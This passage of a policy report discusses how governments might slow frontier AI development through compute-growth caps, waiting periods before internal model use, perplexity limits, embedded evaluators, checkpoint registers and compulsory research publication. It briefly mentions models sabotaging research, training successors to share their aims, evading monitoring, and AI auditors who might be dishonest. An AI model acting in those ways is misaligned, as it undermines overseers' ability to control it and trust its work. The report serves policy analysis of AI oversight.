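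| Yearly growth in chips during the phase-out | Margin of 17 | Margin of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 4.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.58× | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| No growth | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

If chip stocks grow as fast as the limit, the phase-out never ends. Limiting new chips so that stocks grow 1.58 times a year instead of 2.5 would shorten the phase-out by more than 40%.

The regulator would need a similar schedule for limits on how companies use their chips. If it raised the share for capability research from 15% to 64% in equal proportional steps over three years, the share would grow 1.6 times a year. With a chip stock growing 2.6 times a year, research compute would grow 4.2 times a year, about as fast as training compute grew before any cap. If the regulator made the same increase in one year, research compute would grow elevenfold that year.

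It would have to know the size of the margin to set either schedule, so the register and the audited reports would need to exist well before the cap began to loosen. Both would have to continue until the margin was gone. That could be difficult, because governments usually relax a rule when support for it is weakening, and companies would be asking to drop the inspections too. A schedule written into the cap would not help if a court struck down the whole law.

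Someone also has to decide when to loosen the cap and what evidence should halt the loosening. For a national rule, the government could use the capability measurements that the AI Futures Project proposes, and slow the phase-out if capability rose faster than expected. Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same time and by the same amount. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute but has no real procedures for joint decisions. Without them, a dispute over the next increase could end the deal abruptly, which a gradual phase-out is meant to avoid.

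Waiting too long is also risky, because an eight-year phase-out might outlast the agreement behind it. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely survived two years. Governments would be more likely to finish a phase-out if they limited chip stocks from the beginning, while the margin was still small.

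## Rules that limit finished models and new methods

Even a strict limit on chips would barely affect stores of finished models and training recipes, because storing them takes very little hardware. To control these stores, a government would have to regulate how companies use new models, how capable those models may be, or what happens to the research behind them.

### Waiting before a new model may help with research

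A growth cap doesn't limit how much a company's staff can use an unreleased model to develop the next one, because that use is inference rather than training. A waiting period forbids this use for a set time after training. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment in November 2026. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could then extend substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connects the shorter voluntary wait with pressure from investors and competitors.

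In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A stricter version, which elifland and romeo call a freeze, would bar companies from using any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the two shorter waits with the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. They estimated how much each wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The table shows their results beside Lifland's estimates for two earlier milestones.

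| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model that has already finished its own wait, which is only slightly weaker. Suppose better models make research 1% faster every day, so that without a rule its speed grows tenfold in 230 days. With a 14-day wait, research runs about 12% slower than it would with the newest model, and the tenfold rise takes about a month longer. A 60-day wait adds about three and a half months, and a nine-month lag adds roughly a year. The total delay is longer than the wait in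 each case because slower research also postpones the models that would have sped up later research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models lead to the point of no return and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the total gain is 84 days. That is more than twice the modelled figure, but Häggström still considers it hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock compare their results with the extra year or two that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoped a slowdown might provide. Of the waits discussed here, only the nine-month lag comes close.

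These estimates depend on a model whose dates are very uncertain. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) used a model derived from the AI Futures Project's and changed one assumption about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a promising result has real value. This moved the predicted date when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month shift is far larger than the delay from a 60-day wait.

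Lifland's estimates also assume that the rule covers every improvement to a model, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, unless the regulator compared each new version with the last one to complete a wait.

### The stock that a waiting rule creates

As Larsen and colleagues point out, a waiting rule itself creates a store of capability, because the company always has newer models that its researchers may not use. If effective compute grows 4.8 times a year, as in the earlier examples under a growth cap, the newest model has 6% more effective compute than the newest usable one with a 14-day wait, 30% more with a 60-day wait and 3.2 times as much with a nine-month lag. Under a freeze the gap keeps growing, to a factor of 4.8 after one year and about 110 after three.

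If the rule ended suddenly, staff could switch to the newest model within a day. In the example where research gets 1% faster every day, ending a nine-month lag would make research almost three times as fast overnight. The regulator could avoid this jump by shortening the lag gradually. If it cut the lag by one month every quarter, researchers would get four months of model improvements every three months, and the lag would be gone after 27 months.

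The main drawback of a waiting rule is that it keeps the best tools out of useful research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Auditors would also have to inspect a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research.

A long lag does have some advantages that a compute cap lacks. It postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. It also slows development most if AI turns out to speed up research greatly, which is when a slowdown matters most. People who doubt that AI will do this have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to slow development only slightly.

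### Release as a condition of research use

A rule that makes a company wait before its own researchers can use a new model doesn't require the company to release the model, so the company could keep it from the public until the wait ended. The AI Futures Project expects that with a nine-month wait, the company would probably release the model before then to earn money from it.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would close this gap by counting only days of public availability. No model could help build its successor until it had been public for at least 90 days. Without such a rule, Patel expects internal models to move further ahead of public ones. A public release needs misuse filters, legal work, secure arrangements with cloud companies and extra training in tasks such as making slides, none of which helps a company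 build its next model. Companies may also fear a political backlash if each release threatens more jobs. And as research speeds up, the same delay between internal and public use will mean a larger difference in capability.

Some people argue that the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that if a company can't trust its safeguards when the public uses a model, it shouldn't trust that model to build a more powerful one. This reply is convincing about the risk of losing control of a model, but less so about misuse. A few thousand employees are much less likely than millions of anonymous users to attack computer systems with a model like Mythos Preview, so a model can be too dangerous to release and still reasonably safe inside the company.

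Patel would allow filtered releases, even of models that refuse to help with frontier AI research. Under his rule, Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 for research once Fable 5, which has the same parameters but more filters, had been public for long enough. Outsiders would therefore know that a strong model existed and could study most of its behaviour, but some of its capability would stay in reserve.

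Staged release could also spread out a jump in capability that had already built up. If a company had held back nine months of progress, a factor of 3.2 in effective compute, it could release the models in three steps of about 1.5 times each. Schools, employers and people who defend computer systems would have time to adjust after each step. A growth cap can't do this because it doesn't set release dates. However, users would wait longer for the best model, and the steps would not slow the company's own use of it.

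### Limits on how well a model predicts text

A waiting rule only delays a company's use of a model, while a capability limit can bar the company from building it. Pachocki proposes basing capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token.

Suppose a model reads four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The geometric mean is 35%. Perplexity is one divided by that, or 2.8, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model gives all four a probability of 50%, so its perplexity is 2. The natural logarithm of perplexity falls from 1.04 to 0.69. On OpenAI's own test, a fall of that size would take a model from slightly worse than GPT-3.5 to the range where the company expects further transformative abilities.

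Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross an agreed limit until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen and colleagues note that the proposal doesn't specify who would judge whether the milestone had been reached.

A limit on perplexity covers improvements in training recipes, which a cap on compute growth misses. A recipe that doubles efficiency makes the next model permitted under the cap more capable, but under a perplexity limit it only reduces the compute needed to train a model at the limit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR commenter who prefers limiting perplexity to limiting compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

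Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has three objections, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) sets out with figures.

He first argues that perplexity does not measure what models learn after pre-training. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability (137 against 149). A perplexity limit set between the two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a limit of 140 on the capability scale would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5.

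Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat at almost no cost by changing the training in a way that worsens the model's score without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A much smaller distortion would be enough. If a model gave one token in every hundred a probability of one in ten billion, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.23. A model that would otherwise score 0.70 would then score about 0.93, making it appear slightly weaker than GPT-4, which scored 0.91. Auditors could find a crude trick like this by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. Changes that might have an honest purpose, such as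 training a model to predict several tokens at once or splitting text into tokens differently, would be harder to judge.

Third, Kaplan worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and simulated settings in which models practise) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn today's base models into an AI that fully automates AI research. If so, a perplexity limit could fail even if every company obeyed it.

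Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Limits on all of these would be harder to get around than a limit on perplexity alone, though each needs its own tests. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring internal models on a broad index and keeping some of the tests private, so that companies can't train for them.

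### Whether a capability limit reaches stored recipes

A capability limit applies to the model a recipe produces, not to the recipe itself. A developer can still use a scaling ladder to predict how well a forbidden model would perform, because the test models are all far below the limit.

Recipes can therefore build up faster under a capability limit than under a growth cap. Suppose a perplexity limit stays fixed for a year while training efficiency triples and a developer's chip stock grows 2.5-fold. The gap between what the developer could train and what it is allowed to train then grows 7.5-fold in effective compute (3 × 2.5). Under a growth cap of 1.6 times a year, the gap would grow only about 1.6-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.6) if the developer used each new recipe straight away. After three years, the gap would have grown about 420-fold under the capability limit and 3.8-fold under the growth cap.

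| Rule | Growth in the gap after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth cap, with new recipes in use | 1.6× | 3.8× |
| Fixed perplexity limit | 7.5× | 420× |

Most of this difference exists because the perplexity limit holds back more progress. A limit that rose steadily would leave a smaller gap. Post-training would also continue, so finished models would keep improving and the final jump in capability would be smaller than 420 suggests.

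Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary perplexity limit would do more good than harm. They think an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that governments might keep the limit or lift it gradually. But they consider other ways of slowing AI better, and would like this one much more if it also limited research on pre-training methods. Such a rule would cover training recipes before anyone used them at full scale. But inspectors would have to monitor small experiments and decide which ones were improving pre-training, and they would be most likely to miss the innovations that needed the least compute to develop.

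### Evaluators inside the companies

For any of these limits to work, someone has to test internal models. Amodei wants the law to require "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who would independently judge a company's safety practices and check that its safeguards worked as described. Anthropic has begun working with some, and he notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, which found the following month that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast with help from AI, according to the Straits Times.

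A regulator that saw only training compute would have missed that speed-up, because it came from using models rather than from a larger training run. An evaluator with full access could also compare unreleased models with public ones and read the test results for new training recipes. Embedded evaluation is therefore one of the few ways to find a stored recipe before a developer uses it to train a large model. The evaluator could report the recipe, but stopping anyone from using it would require a separate rule.

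The main drawback of auditing is that it exposes trade secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing, since a company could shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards. This would protect secrets better than using human auditors, but someone would have to make sure that the AI auditors had been honest.

Governments could also limit risk directly. In an example from the AI Futures Project, independent assessors estimate the chance that each company's work will cause a catastrophe, and no company may exceed about 1% a month. If three companies all stayed at that limit, the combined chance would reach 40% in about 17 months. The project admits that this is enormously high, but it assumes a 75% chance without the rule.

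Unlike the other limits, a forward-looking assessment could take stored recipes and spare chips into account before a company used them. It could also reward a company for choosing a safer method that needed more compute. But the result would depend heavily on judgement. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. In August, the project called this regime its best guess at the ideal, though it warned that preparing it would take time. Lifland now argues that limits on research compute are a better way to slow development at present. Both he and Amodei would still let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

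### A register of completed models

An evaluator needs to know which models exist. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers file a "hash" of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact parameters. Changing a single parameter produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the code. The auditor could later confirm which checkpoint a company was using and when the company had registered it, without holding a copy that someone might steal.

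Under annawang's rule, the company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after filing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large groups of agents or very long tasks, take longer to appear. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the rule by making many small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one named checkpoint.

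The company could continue training a checkpoint during the wait, so the model could keep getting stronger, but each later version would need its own hash and wait. annawang also considered forbidding this training, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and that delaying training would let unused methods build up.

A register would show how many finished models a company was holding, which a record of training compute can't show. It would be cheap to run, but a company could leave a model off it, so the auditor would have to compare the register with logs of large training runs. Each entry would also need test scores, because a hash contains no information about a model's capability.

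Anthropic has published some of the information such a register might contain. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The company published this voluntarily and could stop at any time.

### Publishing research while banning dangerous methods

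Plan A, the proposed US–China deal, would control methods more directly. It would make companies publish all their AI research and let an international consortium ban the most dangerous methods. Publication would make the deal easier to verify and let more people contribute to safety research. It would also give companies less reason to work on capability, because rivals would share the benefits of any discovery.

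A growth cap cannot stop companies from keeping methods secret, but compulsory publication prevents them from stockpiling those methods, as long as auditors can confirm that they publish everything. Once a permitted method is public, every developer can use it in its next training run, so capability rises in small steps and no company can surprise the others.

The steps might be larger than before, though. Suppose five developers each discover a different change that makes training 30% more efficient. Each gains only that 30% if they keep the changes secret, but if they publish, all five could combine the changes and become about 3.7 times as efficient (1.3⁵), or somewhat less if the improvements overlap. The weaker incentive to do research might offset this in the long run, but publication would first help everyone catch up with the best methods.

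Publishing banned methods would help inspectors, who would know what to search for in a company's code, but every developer would also learn how to use the methods if the deal collapsed. The software overhang that Davidson warns about would then be available to everyone, instead of each method being limited to its inventors and anyone who had stolen it. A country that left the deal could start using all the published methods without having to invent or steal them.

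The consortium could instead keep the details of the most dangerous methods confidential. But the inventors would still know them, and outside experts would find it harder to check that the ban was sensible or that companies were obeying it. The AI Futures Project's domestic rule on publishing safety research would let auditors approve the redaction of some material, such as code that reveals how a frontier model is built. A similar procedure might work for banned methods, although each redaction would bring back some of the secrecy that publication was meant to remove.

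Countries outside the deal, and secret projects inside it, would get the published research without giving anything in return. For this reason, the AI Futures Project is much less keen on compulsory publication by the United States alone. American companies would hand their methods to Chinese rivals that had made no similar promise. How much they would lose depends on whether those rivals would have stolen the methods anyway. Its domestic plan therefore requires publication only for safety research, which would leave companies free to build up private stores of other methods.
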